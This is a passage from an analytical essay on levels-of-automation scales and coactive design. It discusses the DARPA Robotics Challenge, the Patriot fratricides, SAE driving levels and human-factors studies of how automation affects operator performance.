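To find out how much is enough, the designer draws up an interdependence analysis table. It breaks the job into small tasks, lists the knowledge, skills and resources each needs, and names a performer for each. The designer rates the performer by colour. Green means the performer can do the task, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the ability but not enough, and red that it has none. The designer then rates how much each teammate could help, and repeats the exercise with a different performer. The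 pattern of colours shows where help is necessary, merely useful or impossible.

The method is easiest to follow with the example of Atlas, a two-legged robot. In a simulation, Atlas had to walk up to a hose and pick it up while a remote operator watched through its sensors. The table below gives the main points in words instead of colours.

| Task | What the robot can do | What the operator can do | What the designers have to provide |
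|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Cannot recognize it | Recognizes it easily | Video for the operator, and a way to show the robot where the hose is |
| Plan the footsteps | Plans a path once it has a target | Spots and corrects bad steps | A view of the ground and the planned steps, and a way to change them |
| Take the steps | Walks and keeps its balance | Can do very little, because signals arrive at least half a second late | A very reliable walking program |
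| Position the hand | Can do it, but not reliably | Can do it, but not reliably | Ways for either to try and for each to help the other |
| Check the grip | Cannot check it | Can check it from a suitable angle | A view that the robot's hand does not block |

The team built a footstep display that laid the planned steps over a laser map of the ground and coloured each step by how dangerous it looked. The Institute's final report on the project, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), describes how the operator could drag the end of the path to a new target or turn the robot to walk sideways. The map made the robot's surroundings observable, the displayed steps made its next moves predictable, and the operator could direct it by dragging the path.

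Labeling the planning "Level 5" would have specified that the operator approves the steps before the robot takes them, but not that the operator has to see the ground under each step. The table also shows when more operator control would be a mistake. Nobody can keep a robot balanced with a half-second delay, so the team worked hard to make the walking program reliable.

### What the robot contest shows

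The team built this system for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the Pentagon research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. In the first round, held in simulation in 2013, 26 teams had to walk a robot over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. Each task had five versions, whose details the teams didn't know beforehand. DARPA delayed the teams' signals and limited how much data they could send, partly to push them towards autonomy. Johnson and colleagues accepted a penalty for using more data and kept the operator closely involved. They won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the second-place team, even though their robot fell 12 times.

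The development of the hose system is more revealing than its score. The developers first recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script that the robot could replay on its own. The script kept failing because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to. The developers then let the operator preview and approve each action, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and making a new one. The system became dependable only when the operator could also change, repeat or skip actions. In the five hose runs, the robot used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

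The second version of the script is close to Level 5 on the short list, and it wasn't good enough. Approval let the operator stop a bad action but not repair it. The team also kept a slow method of moving each joint of the arm separately. This method accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without it. A team aiming for the next level of autonomy might well have removed it.

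The team came second in both later rounds, which used real robots. In the 2015 finals, its Atlas robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and the team won $1 million. By then the time limit and restrictions on communication had forced the team to add more autonomy, including computer vision to help locate objects. In its 2017 report, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition gives its ultimate goal as doing the contest's tasks "completely autonomously", which is surprising because the seven myths came from the same institute. The software described in the report still lets an operator pause the robot, correct a misplaced footstep and carry on, so the Institute wanted people to have to help less often but still be able to.

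These results show that coactive design can produce a very good system, but not that it beats a method based on levels, because the teams also differed in their programmers, their training and, in the later rounds, their robots. In a rival team's review, *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the finalists and found that the leading teams with Atlas robots used autonomy in surprisingly similar ways. No robot in the finals was fully autonomous or fully under remote control. If teams that had never heard of coactive design built much the same thing, the contest is better evidence for sharing work between people and robots than for using coactive design to plan it.

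Atkeson and colleagues also found that operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which caused falls, long delays or failed tasks. Operator error caused one of the Institute's two falls in the finals. Keeping people involved lets them correct the robot, but it also gives them more chances to make mistakes. The Institute had a second operator keep the checklists and watch for errors. Only two of the teams that tried every task got through both days without people having to rescue the robot, a stricter standard than points. Those two included the reviewers' own team but not the Institute's.

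A separate study, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), compared the teams' methods with their performance. The results suggest that balancing the operator's abilities with the robot's was one of several features that helped. This supports the general idea behind coactive design, but a correlation among a small number of very different teams can't isolate the effect of one feature.

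The contest did not end talk of scales, either. The Robot Report, a trade publication, described the Institute's method as a "sliding scale of autonomy". Atkeson and colleagues reported that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from moving single joints to choosing whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. These levels are control options for the operator rather than a ranking of the robot, so they don't conflict with coactive design.

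### The Patriot deaths

A year after the seven myths were published, *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) applied them to Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. Three crew members died in the other two, in which the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

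The general who invited the Army Research Laboratory to investigate suspected that the Patriot crews had not been vigilant enough and had trusted the automation too much. The investigators found causes that went back much further. Tests since the 1980s had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, and later upgrades had not fixed this. The Army either didn't tell the crews about the problem or didn't tell them what to do about it. It trained them in fixed drills, discouraged them from questioning the machine, and often gave key positions to its least experienced people. After the Gulf War of 1991, it had also cut back their training, believing that automation made expertise less necessary.

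On the chart, this is over-trust, because the Army let the system act more freely than its ability to identify aircraft justified. The case also shows that we can learn little from a system's level about who is really in charge. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that when Patriot shot down the Tornado, it was in a mode that fired automatically unless a human overrode it. That mode corresponds to Level 6. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 later, after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The crew could formally veto the shot, but they had neither the knowledge nor the encouragement to use the veto well.

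None of this shows that levels caused the deaths. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw blame "undisciplined automation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch. They don't mention a numbered scale. A scale might have helped. The Army had avoided the automatic mode because the weapon was so lethal, then adopted it because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a human to approve each shot. The crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but their training didn't change. A rule requiring new training whenever a weapon moved from human approval to human veto could have prevented this mismatch, and such a rule needs names for the two categories.

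Assigning a system to a category doesn't by itself produce a competent crew, so someone would also need to enforce the training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis combat system and concludes that organizations can use the same tools in very different ways. Human supervision can differ a great deal even when the technical level is identical.

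### Adoption and missing experiments

Parts of coactive design have spread beyond the Institute. A bibliography published by CPS-VO, an online community for research on systems that combine software and physical machinery, lists a guide to human-machine teaming with ten themes, among them observability, predictability and directability. The guide includes interview methods and interface requirements that engineers can adapt. The Institute also presented coactive design to NASA and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. The guide and the presentations are evidence of interest, but they don't show how many engineers used the method or whether those who did stopped using levels.

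A direct comparison would be the most important evidence. Researchers could give similar design teams the same robot and the same job, have some plan with levels and others with interdependence tables, and then test the results with operators who didn't know which method each team had used. Neither the contest nor *Coactive Design* included such a comparison. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have thought of their displays without the method, but they claim that others can repeat it and that it provides a standard for judging the result. This is plausible, and a comparison of several teams would be a good way to test it.

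The method also takes more work than assigning a label, because a designer has to fill in a table for every part of a job and revise it as the machine improves. For a disaster robot, this is probably worth the effort. But a buyer choosing between two cars won't read the tables, and a regulator would still have to decide which entries matter.

### A forecast that has aged

Under the sixth myth, Bradshaw and colleagues predicted that for the foreseeable future even the brightest machines would be "limited in the generality, if not the depth" of their reasoning, adaptability, social skills and senses, and that people would remain the flexible partners. Hoffman and Johnson were still doubtful five years later. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), written with Nadine Sarter and John Hawley, they listed the claim that computers would match and surpass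 human-like reasoning among technologists' enthusiasms, and warned that automation rarely lives up to its promise.

By the end of 2026 a single AI model could prove new mathematical theorems, write large programs, converse on almost any subject and carry out long tasks by itself. The forecast was wrong about how general machine reasoning would become. It has held up better for physical work, because a model that succeeds at computer tasks can't necessarily get a robot across rubble.

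The sixth myth depends most directly on the forecast. Part of the argument against it, that machines are narrow and people are broad, so each will always need the other, is much weaker now. The other part, that automation changes people's work even when it succeeds, doesn't depend on how general machines are. The fifth myth is in a similar position. Bradshaw and colleagues noted that experts had crucial roles in virtually all of the hardest deployments up to 2013, such as military drones and planetary rovers. More capable machines may need fewer experts, but any machine that works alongside people still has to coordinate with them.

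The seventh myth is that full autonomy is both possible and desirable. The article calls full autonomy "barely possible", which is harder to defend as machines take on a wider range of work. Its objection to the claim that full autonomy is desirable doesn't weaken in the same way, because desirability depends on who bears the consequences and what people want to control. The objection to the fourth myth holds in its strict form, since no machine or person is competent at everything, but it is less informative about a machine that is competent at a great many things.

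The case against the first three myths doesn't depend on the forecast. Autonomy can still mean two things, a single ranking of machines depends on the weights, and engineers can't add autonomy as a separate part. If NASA put a far better AI model on a rover, the rover would move to the right on the chart, but NASA would still have to decide how far to let it drive.

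## The objection that levels imply progress towards removing people

Bradshaw and colleagues argued that levels measure autonomy badly. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) worry more about the expectations they create. The two social researchers had spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving cars. They think the six driving levels encourage people to believe that automation advances in a line, with each step replacing human work until no humans are involved. People who believe this will ask when driverless cars are coming, but may never ask where they would be useful, who would benefit or who would pay.

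Stayton and Stilgoe also complain that the levels hide the conditions a vehicle depends on. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport are both Level 4, although they have little in common. Stayton and Stilgoe want developers to describe those conditions and to stop numbering the categories.

Stayton and Stilgoe object most to the top of the scale. In 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a scale that ended with full automation at Level 4. A German research institute published another, whose highest category still had limits on where the car could drive. SAE largely adopted the German version and added Level 5 for a car without such limits. Stayton and Stilgoe call this level utopian and quote John Krafcik, who as head of Waymo in 2018 doubted that anyone would ever reach it. Level 5 does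 have one use, as a reminder that a Level 4 car can't go everywhere.

The argument combines three claims: that the numbers suggest an order, that the order is false, and that the suggestion changes what companies build and what people buy. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the numbers could easily give the public a false idea of progress while engineers ignored them.

### Mindell's three myths

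The three beliefs come almost unchanged from *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) by David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who had also built undersea robots. Mindell co-supervised Stayton's master's thesis, *Driverless Dreams* (2015), which already criticized NHTSA's levels for leaving out designs that combine human and automatic control. In a talk at Google, Mindell read out the book's list: the myth of linear progress, from human to remote to autonomous machines; the myth of replacement, in which machines take over human jobs one for one; and the myth of full autonomy.

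Mindell's evidence comes from places that are hard for people to reach. In the 1980s, engineers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution expected remote robots to replace crewed submarines, and autonomous robots to replace remote ones. But remote operation brought more people into the dive. Their submarine Alvin carried a pilot and two other people. Their robot Jason carried nobody, but the excerpt *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes a control room with a pilot, an engineer, a navigator, a data logger, a chief scientist and space for ten or twenty others. Autonomous vehicles followed, but engineers gave them acoustic links so that people on the ship could stay in contact with them, and some later vehicles switch between remote and autonomous operation.

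The Moon landings are an even better example of a more sophisticated computer giving people more control. Engineers on the Apollo computer at first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home, but the finished spacecraft had a wide range of controls. During the first landing, Neil Armstrong switched from a highly automated targeting mode to one in which the computer still stabilized the craft while he steered it and set its rate of descent. Soviet spacecraft of the time had less sophisticated analog computers and left their crews much less to do.

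Mindell calls this kind of design the "perfect five", after the middle of Sheridan's ten levels. The operator can move the machine up or down the scale as the situation requires. So Mindell uses a numbered scale to argue against aiming for the top. An ordered scale, such as oven temperature, doesn't have to have its best value at one end. Numbering the levels is a problem only when people also assume that more automation is better or inevitable.

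These cases disprove a general law that technology moves towards full autonomy, but they can't show that it never does. Mindell chose expensive, unusual machines with teams of experts behind them, doing exploratory work that nobody could fully specify beforehand. A commute is repetitive, and a commuter who wants to sleep in the car has a reason to remove the human operator that a marine geologist doesn't have.

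### How people read the numbers

People who see categories numbered from 0 to 5 probably think that 5 is more of something than 4. But surveys have mostly tested whether people understand the categories, not whether they read the numbers this way.

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, surveyed 292 drivers with an average age of just over 60. Of these, 111 read SAE's terms and definitions, and the rest read plainer ones, such as "Assisted Driving" and "Driverless". For each of six types of automation, the drivers ticked which tasks they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They averaged 2.77 out of five points per type, while tossing a coin for each box would average about 2.5. They did best at the two ends of the scale. The plainer terms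 significantly improved scores for two types, significantly lowered them for two, and made no significant difference for the other two.

This is strong evidence that drivers, at least older ones, struggle with the definitions. It is weak evidence about numbering, because the survey presented the types in random order under names such as "Partial Driving Automation". The poor results for the plainer terms also suggest that removing the numbers wouldn't end the confusion.

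Drivers who try the systems don't seem to think in levels either. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) took 20 people on 90-minute drives near San Francisco in a Volvo that a hidden driver controlled from the back seat. The car imitated a Level 2 system and a Level 4 system for traffic jams. In interviews, they talked about when they could use each system, what the car did and what they had to do. They understood that Level 2 needed their attention and that Level 4 let them relax, but they were unsure who was in control at Level 2. They also described the Level 2 system as steering and the Level 4 system as only controlling speed, which is the wrong way round.

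The best evidence on how drivers view the numbered levels is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Each year about 2,000 people watched a video explaining the levels, and the Foundation analysed the answers of licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding. Depending on the year, 20% to 26% of these drivers said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 2 car if cost were no barrier, and 23% to 24% said a Level 3 car. Level 5 was the level fewest drivers considered safest. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, and 81% at Level 5.

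The Foundation also had answers from 316 drivers at both the start and the end of the period. Of those who had first chosen Level 2, 28% moved up and 20% moved down. Of those who had chosen Level 3, 23% moved up and 41% moved down. Some of this drift towards the middle may be chance, but these drivers don't seem to equate a higher level with a better car. They could still believe that the technology is heading towards Level 5, even if they don't want it to, but the survey didn't ask whether they did.

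People also misunderstand self-driving cars when no numbered levels are involved. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a survey of 2,186 people in Britain and Northern Ireland for the UK Department for Transport. Around half either wrongly believed they could buy a self-driving car in the UK or didn't know whether they could. The survey dealt with words and brand names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". People who claimed to know the most about self-driving cars typically overestimated what current systems could do. Marketing and news coverage could therefore cause much of the misunderstanding that critics blame on the levels.

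Surveys can add to the confusion. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, a 2021 opinion piece in Streetsblog USA, criticized researchers who had graded drivers against the "SAE definition of self-driving". SAE recommends against the term "self-driving" because people use it in several incompatible ways, so drivers who failed the test may have understood SAE's standard at least as well as the researchers did.

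### What SAE's disclaimer can do

SAE International replies that it never ranked the levels. The current edition of its standard has a section headed "Level Assignments are Nominal, Rather than Ordinal, and are Never Fractional", where SAE writes that the levels "do not specify or imply hierarchy" in "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment", and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2.

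This answers the accusation that SAE claims cars must progress from one level to the next, but it is less convincing as a description of the scale. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 adds something that the system does, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it does it, so the levels are ordered, even if not by merit. SAE would be more accurate if it called the levels ordinal in the amount of driving they automate and warned readers not to infer anything else.

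The rest of the standard also makes the warning harder to believe. The level names run from "No" through "Partial" and "High" to "Full". SAE refers to "lower levels", and says that a Level 5 feature is not automatically "demoted" to Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle. It calls Level 5 the "inverse analog" of Level 0, and defines automation, following the *Oxford English Dictionary*, as using devices "to replace human labor". A careful reader who reaches the warning, on page 36 of 41, could still see the levels as a progression from people to machines.

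SAE's table of roles, by contrast, lists one entry for the human at Level 0, four at Level 2 and seven at Level 3. Counting entries is crude, since the single entry at Level 0 covers all the driving, but the added entries are real tasks, such as judging when to switch the system on or off. Even at Levels 4 and 5, the table allows for a remote assistant or a dispatcher. Few car buyers will read the table, but it is good evidence against the idea that automation replaces human work one for one.

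The disclaimer that the levels are not a ranking only helps people who read it. Lawyers and engineers who use the standard professionally can take care to follow it, but most other people see a chart, a headline or an advertisement. When Templeton discussed an early edition in *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, the full text cost $70 and the chart was free. Suppliers still advertise "Level 2+", although they have had years to learn that the levels are not a ranking.

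Researchers could test how much the numbers matter by showing one group the numbered chart, a second group the same chart with the disclaimer beside it, and a third group the same categories with unordered names. They could then ask everyone which system is best, which is hardest to build and which will come next. None of the surveys above did this. The claim that numbers suggest an order is very plausible, but it is not yet known how much a disclaimer weakens that impression.

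### The order in which driverless vehicles arrived

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car in its early days, wrote in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that "none of those stages existed" when NHTSA published its levels. In his view, officials had turned guesses about future products into a sequence. He also thinks it was a mistake to define a car by what the human does, which he compares to defining the "horseless carriage" by what the horse does.

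The charge goes too far. In the earlier critique, Templeton described Levels 0, 1 and 2 as what carmakers were already building. It is fairer to say that the upper levels described products nobody had yet sold, and that nobody knew whether companies would reach them by way of the lower ones. Templeton's two accounts and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's report give the following order, with today's SAE levels:

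| Date | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2007 | Prototypes completed two DARPA races without human help | 4 |
| January 2014 | The Navia, a slow campus shuttle with no steering wheel, went on sale | 4 |
| 2014 model year | The Mercedes S-Class offered a traffic-jam assistant that needed supervision | 2 |
| After the Navia | Tesla offered Autopilot | 2 |
| By 2018 | Audi announced a system that could drive unsupervised in traffic jams | 3 |
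| By 2026 | Robotaxis carried the public in several US cities | 4 |

The Navia is Templeton's favourite example because it was a Level 4 product that reached the market so early. But although the 2018 article presents Autopilot as the first Level 2 product on sale, the earlier one mentions the Mercedes, so Level 2 and Level 4 arrived at about the same time. The Navia was also limited to about 20 km/h, and its makers recommended it only for private roads. It is still a clear exception to a sequence in which Level 4 comes after Level 3.

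Google's history matters more because Google was aiming for public roads. Its engineers first considered a highway car that a human would sometimes drive, and Templeton was among those who argued instead for a city taxi that operated within a limited area. Ken Goldberg, reviewing Mindell's book in *Nature*, recalled that Google had announced that the least reliable component of its cars was the human trying to take over. Google responded by removing the steering wheel. Waymo, which grew out of this project, considered Level 3 a bad idea. Many other newcomers also went straight for driverless vehicles, while established carmakers mostly built up from driver assistance.

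Only one of the two routes, the carmakers', resembled the scale, so the levels were wrong as a forecast of the order of deployment for the industry as a whole. Both routes still coexist in 2026. Most newer cars have the features that make up Level 2, while robotaxis drive without a human driver in limited areas. The AAA Foundation reports that individuals cannot yet buy a fully automated car.

Mindell's forecast has had mixed results. In *Should cars be fully driverless?*, Dizikes (2015) reported that Mindell predicted Google's fully driverless model would not be the most successful, and that he called full automation "a loser of an approach" in many other fields. Robotaxis that carry paying passengers are hard to describe as a losing approach. But supervised systems have reached far more people, so his narrower prediction about Google's model could still prove right.

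### Fields that did remove people

A scale that points towards fewer people may be accurate in some fields. Long-distance airliners of the 1940s often carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment made those three jobs unnecessary one after another, until only the pilots remained. A scale of cockpit automation drawn in 1950, with fewer crew at each step, would have predicted the next few decades rather well. Lifts also lost their attendants, and some metro lines now run with no staff on board.

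Airliners are also one of Mindell's main examples of people staying in control, and both descriptions are correct. The crew shrank step by step but stopped at two, because pilots still manage the systems and correct their mistakes. The early steps did not reliably show where the process would end.

Removing people entirely seems easiest when the task is narrow and the surroundings are controlled. A lift, for example, travels in a shaft and doesn't have to deal with other traffic. Stayton and Stilgoe accept that levels have worked better where designers can constrain the environment. This makes it reasonable for levels to imply progress towards removing people from a particular machine in a particular place, but it doesn't justify assuming the same progression for every road in every city.

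Removing someone from the vehicle may also move the work elsewhere, as it did with the Predator drone and its large support staff. Mindell therefore prefers to ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when. A lift has a maintenance engineer who visits occasionally, while a robotaxi may have remote helpers, cleaners and people who maintain the maps. Whether total human work has fallen has to be checked case by case.

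A company may test a Level 4 car for years with a safety driver and then take the driver out. This is the biggest change in the programme for passengers and other road users, but it doesn't even change the car's SAE level, because a supervised prototype already counts as Level 4. Stayton and Stilgoe worry that the Level 4 label distracts from the dangers of the testing period, when a bored human has to catch the system's mistakes.

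### Effects on what companies build and people buy

The claim that levels change products has the least evidence. Stayton and Stilgoe argue that the scale directs effort towards sensors and computing power, and away from detailed maps, connected vehicles and better roads. This is plausible, and their interviews put them in a good position to notice it. But they don't identify a company that changed its plans because of the levels, or compare spending before and after SAE published them. In *Talking about automated vehicles* (2021), Hopkins and Schwanen likewise discuss the levels' "performative effects", the ways a description of technology can help bring about what it describes. They reflect critically on the standard but don't measure how large those effects are.

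Ambitions for driverless cars are also much older than the numbered levels. Stayton's thesis opens with a 1925 demonstration in New York, in which a car with nobody at the wheel drove down Broadway while a man in a second car steered it by radio. A year later, newspapers described a similar car as if it drove itself. DARPA's races, which helped start the modern industry, barred teams from sending their cars any signal except an order to abort. That rule rewarded removing people years before NHTSA or SAE published any levels.

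Google's engineers skipped the stages that the scale seemed to imply they should go through, which is evidence against a strong effect. Templeton reports that many people at carmakers loved the idea of a progression because it meant their experience with driver assistance had put them on the right course. The levels may have given these companies a flattering justification for what they were going to build anyway.

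The levels are more likely to have affected regulation. According to Templeton, NHTSA suggested legalizing Level 3 but not Level 4, as if the higher number had to be the later and riskier step. Such a law could have kept a slow driverless shuttle off the road while allowing a faster car that hands control back to a distracted human. However, Templeton names no government that turned the suggestion into law.

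Templeton's most serious allegation is that the levels played a "small, but real role" in the deaths of Tesla drivers who used Autopilot. Templeton suggests that drivers saw Level 2 as an early form of self-driving and stopped watching the road, but cites no crash data or interviews with drivers, and accepts that carmakers and others share the blame. Tesla's manuals told drivers to stay alert, but its cars could go long enough without a mistake to make drivers complacent, whatever they thought about the levels.

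The AAA Foundation's survey gives little support to the idea that level numbers make buyers want more automation, since preferences for Levels 3, 4 and 5 showed no significant rise in six years. Some buyers did pay for the promise of progress. By 2018 Tesla was charging $5,000 for extra sensors and a promise of software that did not yet exist. Customers who bought this package were betting that driver assistance would develop into a driverless car, but Tesla sold it as "Full Self-Driving", without a level number.

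## The case for keeping levels, and whether they predict human performance

Several human factors researchers defend levels because a scale that misleads car buyers could still help engineers decide how much of a job to automate. They think designers who know how much a machine does, and at which stage of the work, can use research to predict how well people will perform with it, both when it works normally and when it fails.

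Much of the defence appeared in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue addressed a worry that research methods were lagging behind the cars, trucks and drones companies were building. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the opening article, and other researchers responded to it.

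### Three ways to keep levels

Kaber, who had studied levels with Mica Endsley in the 1990s, conceded to the critics that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, that researchers relied too much on artificial tasks, and that theories of how people process information might not describe the operators of complex systems. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he still wanted to keep levels because they are handy and because they are the best thing that human factors researchers can offer designers. He therefore opposed throwing them out without a replacement.

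Kaber wanted to refine the levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summed up the 2018 article as a call for descriptions of how people respond to each level, which researchers could use to build detailed design frameworks. He wanted, for example, to specify SAE's driving scale further. A designer could then look up a proposed level and see how it was likely to affect the operator's workload, attention and errors.

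Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who runs simulator experiments for the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, reject both reasons. They argue that a method's bad predictions are no better for the lack of an alternative, and that defending the method may discourage people from looking for one. They are right about predictions, but designers need words for their options, and a list of levels can supply those without predicting anything. Coactive design was also available as a possible replacement by 2018.

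Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at Schlumberger, reviewed two well-known scales and asked whether anyone there found the concept of levels useful. Nobody did, although a technical group in the industry had been discussing it for five or six meetings. One room of engineers is a small sample, but levels are supposed to help people like them, and some airlines had also given up on rigid levels after trying them.

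Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, makes a more modest claim for levels, treating the level as one design choice among several. Designers also have to choose how wide a range of conditions the software can handle, how many functions it controls, and how much detail the operator has to give when specifying a task. They must decide when the level may change during the work and what the display shows about the automation's state and limits. Two lane-keeping systems could have the same level even though only one shows the driver which lane markings it has detected.

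Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they have to. Reliability is separate from level, so an operator may be less prepared for a failure in a system that fails once a year than in one at the same level that fails every day. The conundrum supports Endsley's view that level matters, but it also means that a designer can't predict from the level alone how well the operator will cope.

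Christopher Wickens, one of the creators of the four-stage model described below, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that both simpler and more elaborate versions of his trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. The simpler version combines stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which is supposed to predict a trade-off between good routine performance and poor recovery from failure.

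Two other contributors were more doubtful. Miller worried that any division into steps, even a good one, loses information. Suppose a scale classes a travel assistant's spending limit as "small" below $1,000 and "large" above it. The scale treats limits of $100 and $999 as equal, but puts $999 and $1,001 in different categories. More steps would reduce this loss but never remove it, and each added step makes the scale harder to use.

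Sheridan, who helped write both the 1978 list and the four-stage model, doubted that levels were much use as a design tool. Jamieson and Skraaning use his comparison to a bridge builder, who has to start with intuitions about what might work before turning to objective tools. Similarly, a list of levels can remind a designer of some options at the start, but it can't be used to calculate whether the design will work.

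### Four stages and 10,000 profiles

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had been more optimistic. They presented their model as an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its four stages of work, which the 2019 Air Force study also used, are easy to see in a hospital:

1. Information acquisition: the system collects and filters data, for example by alerting a nurse to an abnormal heart rate.
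2. Information analysis: it combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. Decision and action selection: it recommends or chooses a treatment.
4. Action implementation: it carries out the treatment, for example through an automatic pump that delivers a drug.

Each stage has its own level, largely independent of the others. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to a doctor. The ten levels of 1978 mostly describe the third stage. The 2000 model replaces them with an autonomy profile of four ratings.

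These profiles describe systems better than levels do, but there are many more of them. If each of the four stages has ten settings, there are 10,000 possible profiles instead of ten levels. Testing each profile on 20 different people would require 200,000 volunteers. Even three settings per stage would give 81 profiles and require 1,620 volunteers, and the results would apply to only one kind of task.

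Profiles are also hard to rank. Suppose an engineer picks two at random and counts one as more automated only if it is at least as high as the other at all four stages. Each stage has 100 equally likely pairs of settings. The second profile is higher in 45 of them and tied in 10, so it is at least as high 55% of the time. The chance that this holds at all four stages is 0.55⁴, or about 9%. The chance is the same for the first profile, so the engineer can rank only about 18% of pairs. The order of the other 82% depends on how much weight each stage gets, as with the rover and the mower.

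Jamieson and Skraaning worry that researchers who keep refining levels will end up describing one unique situation after another and lose the general predictions that made levels attractive. They quote Harold Price's 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines depended on large amounts of performance data matched to each new design, which he thought would probably never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning say that he has been proved right after 65 years, counting from a 1951 list of what humans and machines each do best. That count is a little unfair to numbered levels, since the ten-level scale came 27 years after that list.

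### Ranking designs by degree of automation

Wickens's degree of automation avoids most of the 10,000 profiles by ranking only the designs that researchers compare. One design has a higher degree than another if it automates the same stage at a higher level, a later stage at the same level, or a later stage at a higher level. For example, a system that recommends a treatment has a higher degree than one at the same level that only suggests a diagnosis.

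The rule that later stages count for more settles some, but not all, of the comparisons that the engineer above could not make. If one system fully automates the diagnosis and another gives a little help with choosing the treatment, the first has the higher level but the second works at the later stage. Degree of automation is therefore an ordinal scale that leaves some pairs, like this one, unranked.

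Wickens and his colleagues predict that as the degree of automation rises, people and machines will together do better at routine work, and the people will have less to do. But they also expect the people to lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next, and to perform worse when the automation fails than people who had less help. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has farther to fall. According to training slides hosted by NASA, the harm should be greatest at the first failure, when people least expect one.

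### What 18 experiments found

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two other researchers tested the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 earlier experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation, with fully manual work at the bottom, and then ranked people's results with those designs. They counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

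They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orders agree. Suppose four designs have degrees 1, 2, 3 and 4, and people's performance with them ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4, where 4 is best. In five of the six possible pairs, people perform better with the higher-degree design, and in the other pair they perform worse. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. It would be 1 if the orders matched perfectly and −1 if they were opposite. With a version of the formula that adjusts for ties, tau is 0.82 when there are three designs and people do equally well with the lower two but better with the highest.

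The team then averaged the taus across experiments:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task in routine work | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks in routine work | 8 | +0.29 |
| Other tasks after the automation failed | 3 | 0 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
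| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The effects were mostly in the predicted direction. More automation went with better routine work, a lighter workload, less awareness and worse recovery from failures. "Failure" here meant that the automation broke down completely after a period of reliable service, so people had to do the whole task by hand.

The evidence is strong only for routine work. If there were no relationship, a result at least that strong would occur about 0.05% of the time. The figure is about 3% for recovery and about 5% for awareness. The published figure for workload is 5.6%, but this seems to be a mistake, because the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 11%. Six experiments found that more automation reduced workload, two found that it increased workload, and four found no relationship.

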